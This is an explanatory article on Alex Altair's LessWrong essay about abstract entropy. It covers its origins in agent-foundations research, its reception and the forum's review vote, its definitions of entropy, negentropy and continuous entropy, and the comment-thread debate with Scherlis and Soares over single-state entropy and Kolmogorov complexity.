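# Alex Altair's "Introduction to abstract entropy" and its use in agent foundations

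## The post, its purpose and its reception

*Introduction to abstract entropy* is an essay that Alex Altair, an independent researcher, published on 20 October 2022 on LessWrong, a forum whose members write about reasoning, probability and the risks of artificial intelligence. Physicists use entropy to count the microscopic arrangements of particles that are consistent with what they can measure about a gas, and engineers use it to work out how far a file can be compressed without losing information. Altair proposed a single definition that underlies both uses, in which the entropy of a state is the number of bits, or yes/no distinctions, needed to tell that state from all the others the system could be in. The definition does not involve heat, energy or physical space, so it applies to a Rubik's Cube as well as to a gas.

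### Why a study of agents led to entropy

Altair had started working at the beginning of 2022 on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He works in a branch called agent foundations. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he says the aim is a precise mathematical account of what an agent is, that researchers could use to work out how agents may behave and how to build safe ones. He compares the theory he hopes for to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of objects, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which did the same for the powers and limits of computing.

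Altair came to this work from outside the usual academic track. *Contributors*, the staff page of Dovetail, the research group he now leads, lists him as a former fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations, and later a scholar in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He dropped out of college twice. Dovetail grew out of a fellowship he ran on a $60,000 grant. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair explains that he wanted the group to represent a research agenda rather than himself. Later that year, Dovetail (2025) announced a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, with Altair and the physicist Alfred Harwood as joint leaders. The group was still recruiting in spring 2026, when applications closed for its *Research Fellowship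 (2026)*.

Optimization is among the first problems on Altair's agenda. He describes it as a process that steers a system's state into a smaller region of the set of possible states. People easily recognise it in a person solving a puzzle or in biological evolution, but Altair wanted a formal definition that would allow him to measure objectively whether, and how much, optimization is happening inside a system. This requires a measure of how small the target region is compared with the whole set, and entropy, as Altair defines it, provides this measure. In a footnote to the first sentence of the essay's introduction, he writes, "The quickest gloss is that optimization is a decrease in entropy," but soon warns that "those six words are hiding innumerable subtleties."

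Altair had not planned to write about entropy. He found the textbooks, Wikipedia articles and popular explainers poor, mainly because each covered only how its own discipline uses entropy, and he decided that readers would need something better before they could follow an account of optimization. The complaint is common. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* attributes part of the confusion to the term's movement between disciplines, and quotes the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd as saying, "Entropy has always been a problem." Altair told his readers that he was not an expert in any of the relevant fields, and thanked ten people for feedback. The essay is best read as an explainer, a kind of writing he thinks the field has too little of. In the 2025 retrospective, he wrote that in three years of research he had "not produced a result."

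### States, bits and Shannon's formula

A *state* is one complete way for a system to be. Three coins in a row, each showing heads or tails, have eight states, and heads-tails-heads is one of them. A *macrostate* is a set of states that share some property. "Exactly one head" is a macrostate of the three coins with three states, one for each position the head could be in. Physicists call individual states microstates to distinguish them from macrostates. Any set of states can be a macrostate, but in practice people pick sets they can recognise from outside the system, such as all the arrangements of a gas that have the same temperature.

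A *bit* is the information gained when a set of equally likely possibilities is cut in half. Someone who learns that the first of the three coins shows heads gains one bit, because the eight possible states are reduced to four. Altair stresses that a bit depends on alternatives. A coin glued to the table heads up carries no bits, because the system has no state in which that coin shows tails.

The *base-2 logarithm* of a number, written log2, is the number of halvings needed to reduce it to one. A player can find one card among 32 with five well-chosen yes/no questions, since the candidates go from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and log2 32 is 5. The logarithm need not be a whole number. It is about 5.7 for a full pack of 52 cards, and for the macrostate "exactly one head" it is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

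All of this assumes that the states are equally likely. When they are not, a *probability distribution* assigns each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a card drawn from a trick pack has a 1/2 chance of being a heart, a 1/4 chance of being a spade, and a 1/8 chance each of being a diamond or a club. A heart is one halving away from certainty, a spade is two, and a diamond or a club is three. In general, an outcome with probability p is −log2 p halvings away from certainty.

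*Shannon entropy*, which takes its name from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is the average of that quantity over the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum runs over every state. For the suit of a card from the trick pack, it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for an ordinary pack, in which each suit has probability ¼. The sum is smaller when the distribution is more uneven. Altair gives the example of a switch that is on in 99% of a system's states and says only that it holds significantly less than one bit. The formula gives about 0.08 bits.

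These terms turn the footnote's gloss into a calculation. Ten coins shaken on a tray have 1,024 equally likely states, or 10 bits of entropy. If someone then turns every coin heads up, only one state remains possible and the entropy falls by 10 bits. If they set only the first four coins to heads, 64 states remain and the entropy falls by 4 bits. Cases in which nobody seems to be steering are harder to classify. A ball that rolls down a hill, for example, also ends up in a small region from many starting points. Altair's list of test cases whose status a good definition should settle includes the ball, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium and the universe as a whole.

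### Reception on LessWrong

By June 2026 the essay had 78 comments and 252 points from readers' votes, the highest score of any post on LessWrong's *Entropy* page. One commenter, who had searched the internet some years earlier for a conceptual explanation of entropy, called it by far the best they had seen.

The most influential response to *Introduction to abstract entropy* came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who said it read like the work of "someone who worked hard to comprehend a topic in full" without adopting the confusions around it. Soares called using the word entropy for the length of a single state's label "a bold move", but was unsure about making the same choice. Much of the comment thread is an argument over whether a single state should have an entropy at all. A moderator later curated the essay, which on LessWrong means choosing it for special prominence, in a notice that consisted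 largely of Soares's comment. A podcast reading followed, and Altair praised the narrator. The podcast's page for the essay credits the illustrations to Anne Ore.

Members gave a more deliberate verdict in the forum's annual review, which covers posts that are at least a year old. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* set out three phases. Members cast preliminary votes from 4 to 17 December 2023, and a post needed at least two to advance. During the next four weeks, anyone could discuss and review the remaining posts. Posts with at least one written review then went to a final vote, which closed on 28 January 2024. Members voted under a quadratic system, in which strong votes used disproportionately more points than weak ones. A rating of 1, for "good", used one point, while a 9, for "a crucial piece of intellectual progress", used 45. Each voter had 500 points, enough to give eleven posts the top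 rating, and going over that limit reduced the weight of all the voter's ratings.

Members had published 5,330 posts in 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), 579 of them entered the nomination phase, 363 qualified for review and 168 reached the final vote, in which 333 people took part. *Introduction to abstract entropy* came 30th (shown as 29 in the published ranking, which counts from zero). According to *Announcing the LeastWrong and review winner post pages*, the site's team gave each of the top 50 posts a permanent page and new artwork. The team had printed books of the results in earlier years but stopped because they took too much staff time.

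Altair's essay nearly missed the final vote because nobody had reviewed it. He then wrote a review himself, which the organisers allowed and even encouraged. He said that he was proud of the craftsmanship, that the essay was "timeless" content, and that it would look great printed in a book. He also suggested that Soares's old comment would make a good review. No one else wrote one. The organisers had asked reviewers to consider whether a post makes accurate claims and how anyone would know, but Altair's short review addresses neither question. The essay's 30th place is therefore good evidence that readers valued it, but much weaker evidence that anyone rechecked it after the arguments of 2022.

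### The instalments that followed

Altair presented the essay as the first of a sequence. He named three subjects for later posts in the introduction and made further promises elsewhere in the essay. The table compares these with what had appeared by June 2026.

| Promised subject | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Entropy for continuous sets of states, such as positions along a line | "Dealing with infinite entropy", 1 March 2023 |
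| Where the second law of thermodynamics comes from, and exactly when it holds | No post on the law itself; a primer on dynamical systems, 10 December 2022 |
| How the named entropies of various fields relate to the abstract one | No post by Altair alone |
| Whether "order" is the same thing as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object | No post by Altair alone |

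Altair believed that the second law, the principle that the entropy of a closed system tends to increase, holds far beyond thermodynamics. To derive it, he would have needed to cover systems that change over time, which the first essay leaves out. The primer covers that groundwork through dynamical systems theory, the study of states that change under fixed rules. The March 2023 post left its detailed derivations for another post, which does not seem to have come out either.

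The evidence for these gaps is good but not conclusive. LessWrong's page on entropy lists only two posts by Altair alone, the essay and its March 2023 sequel, and they are also the only general posts on entropy in Dovetail's list, *Our Writings*. Both lists leave out the primer, so they could be missing other posts too. Altair's working habits would explain an unfinished sequence. He wrote in his research agenda that he drops a task as soon as he decides it is no longer valuable, and that he never publishes as much as he would like. His group has since turned to proving theorems, some of which use entropy.

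The missing post on the named entropies matters most for the essay's argument. Altair claimed that everything called entropy has that name because it comes from the ideas in the essay, but he left the explicit demonstration for later. The essay makes the connection for Shannon's formula and for Josiah Willard Gibbs's equivalent formula in physics. Altair promised a commenter that an upcoming post would explain the older thermodynamic quantity, which physicists measure in joules per kelvin. Others have since worked on that part. In February 2025, Aram Ebtekar linked to such work in a LessWrong post titled "Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity".

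## Entropy as the number of bits that single out a state

In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair says that any method of using bits to single out a state gives a type of entropy, and he describes two such methods in detail. One assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every state, and the other finds the state by asking yes/no questions. The average number of bits differs by up to two between the methods, and the reason for the difference leads to Shannon's formula.

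### Labels, shortest first

There is one binary string of length 0 (the empty string), two of length 1 (0 and 1), and four of length 2, and the number doubles with each additional bit. Labeling states with as few bits as possible means using up the short strings before moving on to longer ones. The entropy of a state is then the length of its label. The pattern of 0s and 1s only distinguishes the label from others of the same length.

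Low-entropy states are therefore rare in every system. At most two states can have an entropy of 1 bit, and at most four can have 2 bits, because there are no more strings of those lengths. Altair thinks counting strings is enough to explain this rarity, and that people tend to look unnecessarily for a metaphysical reason or one peculiar to our universe. He explains the link between low entropy and order in the same way. Crystalline arrangements of particles are a small fraction of all arrangements, so people who care about crystals can give them the short labels. States that are orderly in some other way must then have longer labels, which Altair considers fine as long as the labelling stays the same.

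The average length is easiest to calculate when the number of states, n, is 2^k − 1, because there is then exactly one state for each string of length 0 to k − 1. With 31 states, for example, k is 5.

| Label length | Number of states | Bits used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 31 | 98 |

The average is 98/31, or about 3.16 bits. In general, the bits used add up to (k − 2)2^k + 2, and dividing by 2^k − 1 gives

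average label length = k − 2 + k/(2^k − 1)

For k = 5 this is 3 + 5/31, or 3.16 again. No labelling that gives each state its own string can have a lower average, because this one already uses the shortest strings available. The last term soon becomes negligible as k grows, so the average for a large system is about log2 n − 2. Altair also drops the 2 and uses log2 n, because the 2 hardly matters at that scale.

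### Yes/no questions

In the children's game Guess Who?, each player picks a card showing a person, and the opponent asks questions such as whether the person has blonde hair. The opponent needs the fewest questions, on average, when each one rules out half of the remaining cards, so identifying one of n cards takes log2 n questions when n is a power of two. Under this method, every card has the same nonzero entropy.

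The method suits macrostates, such as a gas at a known temperature, because physicists usually do not care which of the possible arrangements the particles are in. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements.

For 31 states, log2 n is 4.95 bits, which is 1.79 more than the average for shortest-first labels, even though halving the possibilities looks like the best possible strategy. Altair explains that the end of a label carries information. If a player writes down the answers to a fixed series of questions as 1s and 0s, every card gets a label of the same length, so the player knows in advance where it will end. With shortest-first labels, the player doesn't know this. Suppose the hidden state has the label 0, and the player asks whether the first bit is 0. A "yes" does not identify the state, because 00, 01 and many other labels also begin with 0. The opponent must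 also say that the label is finished. The opponent therefore has three possible replies ("yes", "no" and "all done"), and a choice among three can carry more than one bit.

This accounts for the whole gap. A player who learned only the length of the label would gain 1.79 bits on average, which is the Shannon entropy of the lengths in the table. The string itself provides the other 3.16 bits. In large systems, the length provides almost exactly 2 bits. The right average therefore depends on whether the player receives a whole label at once or must ask for it bit by bit.

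### Unequal probabilities

Now suppose the game has nine cards, and a friend picks the "Susan" card half the time and each of the other eight with probability 1/16. A player who kept halving the number of cards would need at least three questions. It is better to halve the probability by first asking whether the card is Susan. If it is, one question was enough, and Susan's label is 1. If not, three more questions will find the right card among the eight equally likely ones left, so each of their labels is a 0 followed by three bits. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 questions.

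These labels differ in length, but the player knows a label is complete as soon as the bits received match it, because no label is the beginning of another. A set of labels with this property is called a *prefix code*. Here, only Susan's label begins with 1, and no card has the label 0 on its own.

Short labels are even scarcer in a prefix code than before. Once Susan has the label 1, no other card's label can begin with 1, which rules out half of all strings. In general, a label of length L takes up a 1/2^L share of the strings. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so once they reach one, shortening one label means lengthening others. The average label length is smallest when each state's share equals its probability p, which makes its label −log2 p bits long. Susan gets one bit and the other cards get four each. The average of −log2 p over all the states is Shannon's H.

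Labels contain whole numbers of bits, so they match this ideal exactly only when every probability is a power of one half. Two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 have a Shannon entropy of 0.92 bits, but a prefix code needs a full bit for each. Engineers come closer to the ideal by giving each long sequence of states a single label.

Altair uses "entropy" for three quantities: the length of a deliberately short label (the usage commenters disputed), log2 n for n equally likely states, and the average of −log2 p.

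### The Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 states, so singling out one of them by yes/no questions takes about 65.2 bits. If the states are instead labelled with binary strings, shortest first, the average label is about 63.3 bits long. Altair gives the solved cube the empty string, so its entropy is zero. The 12 states a quarter turn away (six faces, two directions) can take the next 12 strings, from 0 to 101, which are one to three bits long. If we know only that a cube is in one of these 12 states, the entropy of that macrostate, measured by yes/no questions, is log2 12, or about 3.58 bits. The macrostate "one face is solved" contains far more states, so its entropy is much higher.

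Altair also suggests extending the scheme by labelling each state according to its distance from solved, a natural ranking for solving the cube. These labels count moves rather than bits, so all 12 one-move states would have an entropy of 1, although only two binary strings have that length. A footnote in *Introduction to abstract entropy* addresses part of this problem. Written solutions use one letter for each face and add an apostrophe for an anticlockwise turn, so six of the one-move states get one-symbol labels and six get two-symbol labels. Altair says the difference "comes out in the big-O wash", meaning that changing the notation multiplies the lengths by a constant factor that he can ignore.

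That is reasonable for a rough comparison between a nearly solved cube and a scrambled one, but not for a calculation in bits. The hardest states are 26 quarter turns from solved, and spelling out 26 moves at 3.58 bits each would take 93 bits. This is well above the 65.2 bits needed to single out a state, because many sequences of moves lead to the same state.

### What depends on the labelling

People could swap Altair's labels for the solved cube and a scrambled one, which would give the scrambled cube zero entropy. They could also waste bits by giving every state a label of length 100. But no relabelling can give more than two states an entropy of 1 bit, or bring the average entropy below the minimum, which comes from using the shortest labels first. Altair calls entropy subjective because people choose the labelling, and objective because the entropy of each state is fixed once they agree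 on one. Where a field treats its entropies as simply objective, he says, its rules for describing states are already part of the context.

The number of bits in a system is also fixed, although which states each bit separates may not be. In a system with four states, A, B, C and D, the first bit could separate A and B from C and D. The second could then separate A and C from B and D, or A and D from B and C. Both choices are equally correct, and the total is two bits either way.

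A bit may have no location. Altair imagines a box whose states differ only in the number of balls it contains. Knowing whether the number is odd or even rules out half the states, so it is worth one bit. Removing any ball flips that bit, but the bit is not in any particular ball. He concludes that people often find entropy mysterious because they picture bits as objects inside a thing.

### Negentropy

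*Negentropy* is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. A 3-kilobyte file that losslessly compresses to 1 kilobyte has about 1 kilobyte of entropy and 2 kilobytes of negentropy, since the same space could have held 3 kilobytes of incompressible data.

Altair defines the negentropy of a macrostate M as the maximum entropy, which is that of the whole set of states, minus the entropy of M. If there are N equally likely states and M contains m of them, the negentropy is log2 N − log2 m. This equals −log2 (m/N), or −log2 P(M), where P(M) is the probability that the system is in M. It is the number of halvings needed to get from the whole set down to M. For the 12 states of a Rubik's cube that are one move from solved, it is 65.2 − 3.6, or about 61.6 bits. Unlike entropy, negentropy depends on the number of states outside M. In a system with twice as many states, a macrostate of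 12 states would have the same entropy but one more bit of negentropy.

When the states are not equally likely, Altair chooses to keep −log2 P(M) as the definition of negentropy, even though subtracting the macrostate's entropy from that of the whole set no longer gives the same answer. In the nine-card game, the whole set has an entropy of 2.5 bits, while the macrostate "not Susan" consists of eight equally likely cards and has an entropy of 3 bits. Subtraction gives −0.5 bits, but −log2 P(M) gives 1 bit, since the friend picks one of those eight cards half the time. Only −log2 P(M) still counts halvings of probability, which is the property that matters when people use negentropy to measure optimization.

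### Continuous states

The methods so far do not apply directly to positions, speeds and many other quantities that vary continuously. If a system's states can be listed one after another, each can have a finite label even when there are infinitely many states, because there are infinitely many finite strings. (The average label length can still be infinite, because some probability distributions over such a list have infinite Shannon entropy.) But the points on a line are too numerous to list, so a player trying to guess a number between 0 and 1 would need infinitely many questions to find it exactly.

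In his 2023 follow-up, *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair looks for quantities that stay finite. Some readers asked why he assumed that the universe has infinitely many states rather than a very large finite number. One commenter replied that continuous models do not depend on the answer, since they are also the natural way to describe discrete states whose spacing is too fine to observe.

Altair's first approach is to stop asking questions early. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be anywhere along a four-metre track. Each question can halve the stretch where it might be, so two questions narrow it down to one metre. The *probability density*, which is the probability per unit of length, is 1/4 per metre, and −log2 (1/4) is also 2. When the density p(x) varies from place to place, Altair treats each point as if it belonged to a uniform distribution with the density at that point, and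 takes −log2 p(x) as the number of bits needed to reach a range of length 1 around x. This number is zero at density 1 and −1 at density 2, because a uniform distribution with density 2 is only half a unit long and would have to double in length to fill the range.

The average of −log2 p(x) over the distribution is the *differential entropy*, written h. Altair warns that −log2 p(x) is not the entropy of x, just as a density is not a probability.

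His second approach is to replace the line with a finite set of points and then add more and more of them. With points one millimetre apart, the ball on the track has 4,000 possible positions, or 11.97 bits of entropy. If someone confines it to a single metre, it has 1,000 positions, or 9.97 bits. Both figures grow without limit as the points get closer together, but the difference between them is always 2 bits. Altair splits the entropy for n points into three terms:

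H = h + C + log2 n

The formula becomes exact as n grows. The differential entropy h is finite, and so is C, which depends on how the points are spaced. Only log2 n goes to infinity, and it is the same for every distribution on the same set of points, so subtracting one entropy from another before taking the limit cancels it. Altair compares this to people who live at the tops of skyscrapers and have never seen the ground, but can still measure how much higher one roof is than another. TU Berlin's teaching page *Differential Entropy* similarly describes h as "entropy minus an infinite constant".

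The value of h depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying a variable by α adds log α to its differential entropy (Montasser 2022, *Information and Coding Theory*). Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every length by 100 and so adds log2 100, or about 6.64 bits. The entropy of the ball on the track rises from 2 bits to 8.64, although nothing about the ball has changed. In Altair's interpretation, this happens because the "range of length 1" used to be a metre and is now a centimetre.

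A change of unit adds the same amount to every distribution's differential entropy, so the differences between distributions stay the same. Other changes of variable can alter those differences too. Montasser points out that discs of random size have different differential entropies depending on whether the variable is the diameter, the radius or the area. Suppose one machine makes discs with diameters spread evenly between 0 and 1 centimetre, and another does the same between 0 and half a centimetre. Their differential entropies are 1 bit apart if the variable is the diameter and 2 bits apart if it is the area. Points that are evenly spaced by diameter are unevenly spaced by area, so the average value of C differs between the two machines and no longer cancels.

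The physicist Edwin Jaynes had already published a repair. As Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, observed, the usual formula for h does not come from any derivation. It is Shannon's sum with an integral in its place. Taking the limit of a discrete distribution properly leads instead to

Hc = −∫ p(x) log2 [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Here m(x) is a *reference measure*, which describes how densely the discrete points were packed around x. If m(x) is the fraction of the points per unit of length, Hc equals h + C, the sum of Altair's two finite terms. A change of variable affects p and m in the same way, so their ratio stays the same.

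For the ball on the track, a uniform reference measure is 1/4 per metre. If the ball is confined to one metre, its probability density there is 1 per metre, which is 4 times the reference, so Hc is −2 bits. In centimetres, the densities are 1/400 and 1/100, and Hc is still −2 bits. The minus sign means that the ball's position is 2 bits less uncertain than the reference. The macrostate "in this one-metre stretch" has a probability of 1/4 under the reference, so its negentropy is also 2 bits. Negentropy, unlike entropy, can therefore stay finite and independent of units in a continuous system.

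The repair moves the arbitrary choice from the unit to the reference measure m(x), which has the same role as the agreed labelling in the discrete case. Jaynes admitted that when the continuous variable doesn't come from an obvious set of discrete points, something else has to determine m(x), and the conclusions depend on it. He proposed using the symmetries of the problem. Suppose two people want to estimate the rate of some event using watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both should start from the same formula, and only a density proportional to 1/rate keeps its form when the unit of time changes.

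Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Why Differential Entropy Stinks (And What to Do About It)* gives a more practical interpretation of the reference measure, as the density of the numbers a computer can store. If a format has a fixed number of places after the point, its numbers are evenly spaced, so their density is constant. If it stores only exponents, each number is a constant multiple of the one before, so their density is proportional to 1/x, the same form that Jaynes derived for an unknown rate.

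## Whether a single state can have an entropy

Altair's definition gives each state its own entropy. Adam Scherlis objected in the essay's comments that other fields do not use the word this way. Physicists and information theorists use "entropy" for the average of −log2 p over a whole distribution, and have other names for −log2 p itself. Information theorists call it the *surprisal* of an outcome, because it is larger for less likely outcomes. In the trick pack, a heart has a surprisal of 1 bit and a club has 3 bits, but only the distribution over all four suits has an entropy.

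Altair thought the difference was harmless, because an average is usually the same kind of thing as whatever it averages. An average number of apples is still a number of apples. Scherlis replied that an average number of apples uses the probabilities once, as weights, while entropy uses them twice, as weights and inside the logarithm. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the result is a *cross-entropy*:

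H(P,Q) = −Σ P log2 Q

P describes how often the states occur, and Q is the distribution for which the labels are best. The best labels for the trick pack are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. Using them for an ordinary pack, whose four suits are equally likely, takes 2.25 bits on average, although the entropy is 2 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the *KL divergence*, the average extra length from using labels that are best for the wrong distribution. In Altair's terms, 2.25 bits is the average entropy of the suits under that labelling. Scherlis would say that the entropy is 2 bits whatever the labels are.

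Altair started from single states for two reasons. First, he wanted one definition to cover both Shannon's formula and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, and specialists already call it algorithmic entropy. Scherlis had not realised that Altair wanted to cover both. He apologised and said that this "changes a lot", but did not think it justified the mismatch with ordinary usage. Second, Altair planned to give each state its own degree of optimization, so he needed a number for each state.

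Physicists speak of "the entropy of a macrostate", although a macrostate is a set of states and not a distribution. Scherlis argued that they always have a distribution in mind when they use the phrase, and he is right that the set of states alone does not determine the entropy. If physicists know a system's energy, volume and number of particles, they treat all the matching states as equally likely, and the entropy is the logarithm of the number of states. If they know the temperature T instead of the energy, they give a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For example, if a particle has two possible states and the one with lower energy is twice as likely at a certain temperature, the entropy is 0.92 bits, whereas counting the states would give 1 bit.

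### Description length

Altair was open to another name for the single-state quantity and liked "description length" best. Entropy would then be the minimum average description length. Scherlis liked the name too, but pointed out that entropy and this minimum do not quite match. For two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the best prefix code averages 1 bit, while the entropy is 0.92 bits. For three states with probabilities of about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11, the best code averages 1.23 bits, while the entropy is 1 bit.

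Labelling several outcomes at once brings the average label length per outcome closer to the entropy. Two outcomes in a row, each with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, have four possible results, with probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Labels of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 17/9 bits, or 0.944 bits per outcome. For blocks of three, the best average is 0.938 bits per outcome. According to the web notes *algo info theory*, a prefix code can always get within 1 bit of the entropy. For a block of n independent outcomes, that is within 1/n bits per outcome, so blocks of 100 bring the average to within 0.01 bits of the entropy per outcome.

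The proposed definition also has to specify a prefix code. Without that condition, Altair's shortest-first labels would bring the minimum below the entropy.

### States with several codes

Soares suggested closing the gap by letting a state have more than one code. A code of length L takes up 1/2^L of the strings, and he proposed adding up these shares for all of a state's codes and taking −log2 of the total. For example, if state A has probability 2/3 and state B has probability 1/3, A could have the codes 0, 110, 11110 and so on, and B could have 10, 1110, 111110 and so on. A's shares are 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which add up to exactly 2/3, and B's add up to 1/3. The average of Soares's measure is then exactly the entropy, without coding states in blocks.

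His measure can rank states differently from the length of their shortest codes. A state with five 3-bit codes fills 5/8 of the code space, so it measures 0.68 bits. A state with a single 2-bit code has a shorter shortest code, but it fills only 1/4 of the space, so it measures 2 bits. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, later explained why extra codes should make something simpler. A program that draws a three-dimensional room has to specify a zero point, such as the centre or one of the corners, which makes the program longer. But an equally short program exists for every other choice of zero point, so Soares thinks the extra length should not count as complexity.

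Scherlis still preferred blocks as an explanation, because they use labels that have actual lengths. Nobody can send a message of 0.68 bits.

Soares's measure is a special case of cross-entropy. If P gives probability 1 to a single state s, and Q gives each state its share of the code space, the sum for the cross-entropy H(P,Q) has only one nonzero term, −log2 Q(s), which is Soares's measure of s. The entropy of P is zero because the state is certain. Scherlis disliked calling −log2 Q(s) the entropy of s largely because a reader who knew the standard definition would expect that entropy to be zero.

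### How far they agreed

Scherlis compared using one word for both quantities to calling x × y "the square of x" and leaving the reader to work out y. Soares accepted this and proposed notation based on what information theorists already use. H(P) would be short for H(P,P), the ordinary entropy. H(P,Q) would have two names, the "P-entropy of Q" and the "Q-complexity of P", so the figure for a single state would be its complexity relative to a code. For continuous states, both quantities also need a reference measure. Scherlis agreed with all of this and wondered whether the word "entropy" had been his real objection after all.

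Altair said he might change his terminology, but did not want to think about it until he had published another post. He would also have taken the discussion more seriously if more than two people had been involved. He aimed to explain existing ideas clearly, which he called very different from trying to "propose a unification of the whole field". The essay still defines entropy as a property of a state.

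The notation that Scherlis and Soares agreed on does not cover Altair's shortest-first labels. It treats each state's share of the code space as a probability, so the shares must add up to no more than 1. With shortest-first labels on 31 states, the shares add up to 5, because the labels of each length from 0 to 4 together contribute 1.

Another reader complained that abstract entropy is "just Shannon entropy applied to uniform distributions" and that Altair could have introduced Shannon's formula directly. The description fits the guessing game with equally likely cards and the macrostate of Rubik's Cubes one move from solved, but not the shortest-first labels, which give equally likely states different entropies. The game in which a friend favours the Susan card uses Shannon's formula with a non-uniform distribution, and Kolmogorov complexity does not start from a distribution.

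### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), replaces an agreed list of labels with a programming language. The label for x is the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings.

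On typical data, K(x) agrees with Shannon's entropy. The online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* cites Brudno's theorem about random processes whose long-run averages are the same in almost every run. For almost every sequence from such a process, K grows at the same rate as the entropy. A long series of independent outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 therefore needs about 0.92 bits per outcome, even though K(x) refers only to the one series that occurred. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2023) goes further and describes K(x) as a special case of the entropy of statistical mechanics, up to a bounded error.

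In December 2022, two months after the discussion with Scherlis, Soares turned his point about multiple codes against K(x). Many programs can output the same object, and K(x) counts only the shortest. He proposed what he called alt-complexity:

alt(x) = −log2 Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over every program p that outputs x, so two 17-bit programs contribute as much as one 16-bit program. Soares pointed out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), already works this way. Suppose the only programs that fit the data so far are a 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so the method gives 1 the higher probability, although the shortest program predicts 0.

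He also argued from physics, where a full description of the universe has to fix arbitrary conventions, such as the origin of the coordinates, but the laws work equally well under any of them. K(x) includes the bits needed to specify the convention, whereas alt-complexity combines the programs for all the conventions, so this extra length largely disappears.

Several commenters replied that the two measures can differ by no more than a constant. The result they relied on is Levin's coding theorem. One half is easy: alt(x) is never larger than K(x), because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The theorem supplies the other half,

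K(x) ≤ alt(x) + c

where c depends on the programming language but not on x. The proof constructs a short program for anything that has enough long ones. A machine runs all possible programs in parallel. Whenever a program of length L halts with output x, the machine adds 2^(−L) to a running total for x. Each time that total reaches a higher power of one half, 2^(−k), the machine reserves a new codeword of length k + 1 for x. The codewords reserved for x never take up more of the code space than x's total, and the totals for all objects add up to no more than 1, so the machine never runs out of room. The shortest codeword for x ends up less than 2 bits longer than alt(x). A program that contains this codeword and the instructions for rerunning the procedure outputs x, and the instructions are the same length for every x.

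The theorem requires a full programming language, and a table of codes can exceed the limit. For example, a table could give one state 2^100 codes of 101 bits each. These would fill half the code space, so Soares's method would give the state 1 bit, while its shortest code would give it 101 bits. In a programming language, if x has that many 101-bit programs, it must also have a short one. The theorem also doesn't settle close comparisons, such as five 3-bit codes against one 2-bit code, because c can easily be larger than the difference.

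Soares added a note to his post that accepted the constant bound but kept the argument from physics. If c were 10 bits, a large cluster of long programs could still outweigh the shortest program by a factor of up to 1,024, and he thought our universe looks like such a case. This is weaker than his original claim, since the evidence for alt-complexity can never exceed c bits. Another commenter objected that the idea was not new. Marcus Hutter, a leading researcher in algorithmic information theory, had taught it in a 2014 course, including the proof that the gap is at most a constant.

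The argument then turned partly back in Soares's favour. The commenter who had cited the theorem realised that Soares was mainly interested in predictions about infinite sequences, and the theorem covers only finite strings. For infinite sequences the gap can grow, but it stays within about K(n) after n symbols. For a million symbols, K(n) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant.

Readers later disagreed about who had won. Altair remembered that commenters had convinced Soares that the idea in his title was wrong. Another member replied that they had ended up agreeing with Soares and that the early criticism came from a misunderstanding. Altair's version holds for finite strings, and the reply holds for infinite sequences. Soares had also guessed that using alt-complexity would simplify theorems, though he came to doubt that it would make much difference. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff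 Induction without K-Complexity* offers some support for his original guess. It builds the theory on the combined weight of all programs and reports more elegant results with simpler proofs.

### The entropy of one physical state

Aram Ebtekar brought physics into the question in a February 2025 LessWrong post presenting a paper he had written with Hutter. Ebtekar (2024) had already called Kolmogorov complexity "the most principled way to define thermodynamic entropy" in *Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity*, an announcement to specialists.

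Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, adopt a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács. They divide the possible positions and momenta of a system's particles into cells and treat each cell as one state, x. Its entropy is

S(x) = K(x) + log2 π(x)

where π(x) is the volume of the cell. If all the cells are tiny and equal in size, they can set the volume to 1, which leaves only K(x). If each cell instead contains every arrangement with a given temperature, pressure and chemical composition, K(x) is only a few thousand bits. Almost all of S(x) then comes from the volume, and the formula gives the entropy that physicists usually calculate for a macrostate.

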